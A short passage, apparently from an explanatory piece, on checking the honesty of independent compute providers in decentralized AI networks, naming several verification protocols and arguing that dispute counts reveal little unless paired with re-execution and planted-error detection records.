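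Several companies that build networks of independent providers have developed protocols that would penalize providers for failing such checks, including Gensyn (Verde), ORA (opML), Hyperbolic (Proof of Sampling), Prime Intellect (TOPLOC) and Gradient (VeriLLM). The number of disputes on such a network would be hard to interpret, because honest providers and idle checkers both lead to few disputes. A more useful record would include how many answers checkers re-executed, how many honest answers failed, and how many planted errors checkers found. Truebit's forced errors, which were meant to keep checkers working, would also measure how often checkers notice errors.
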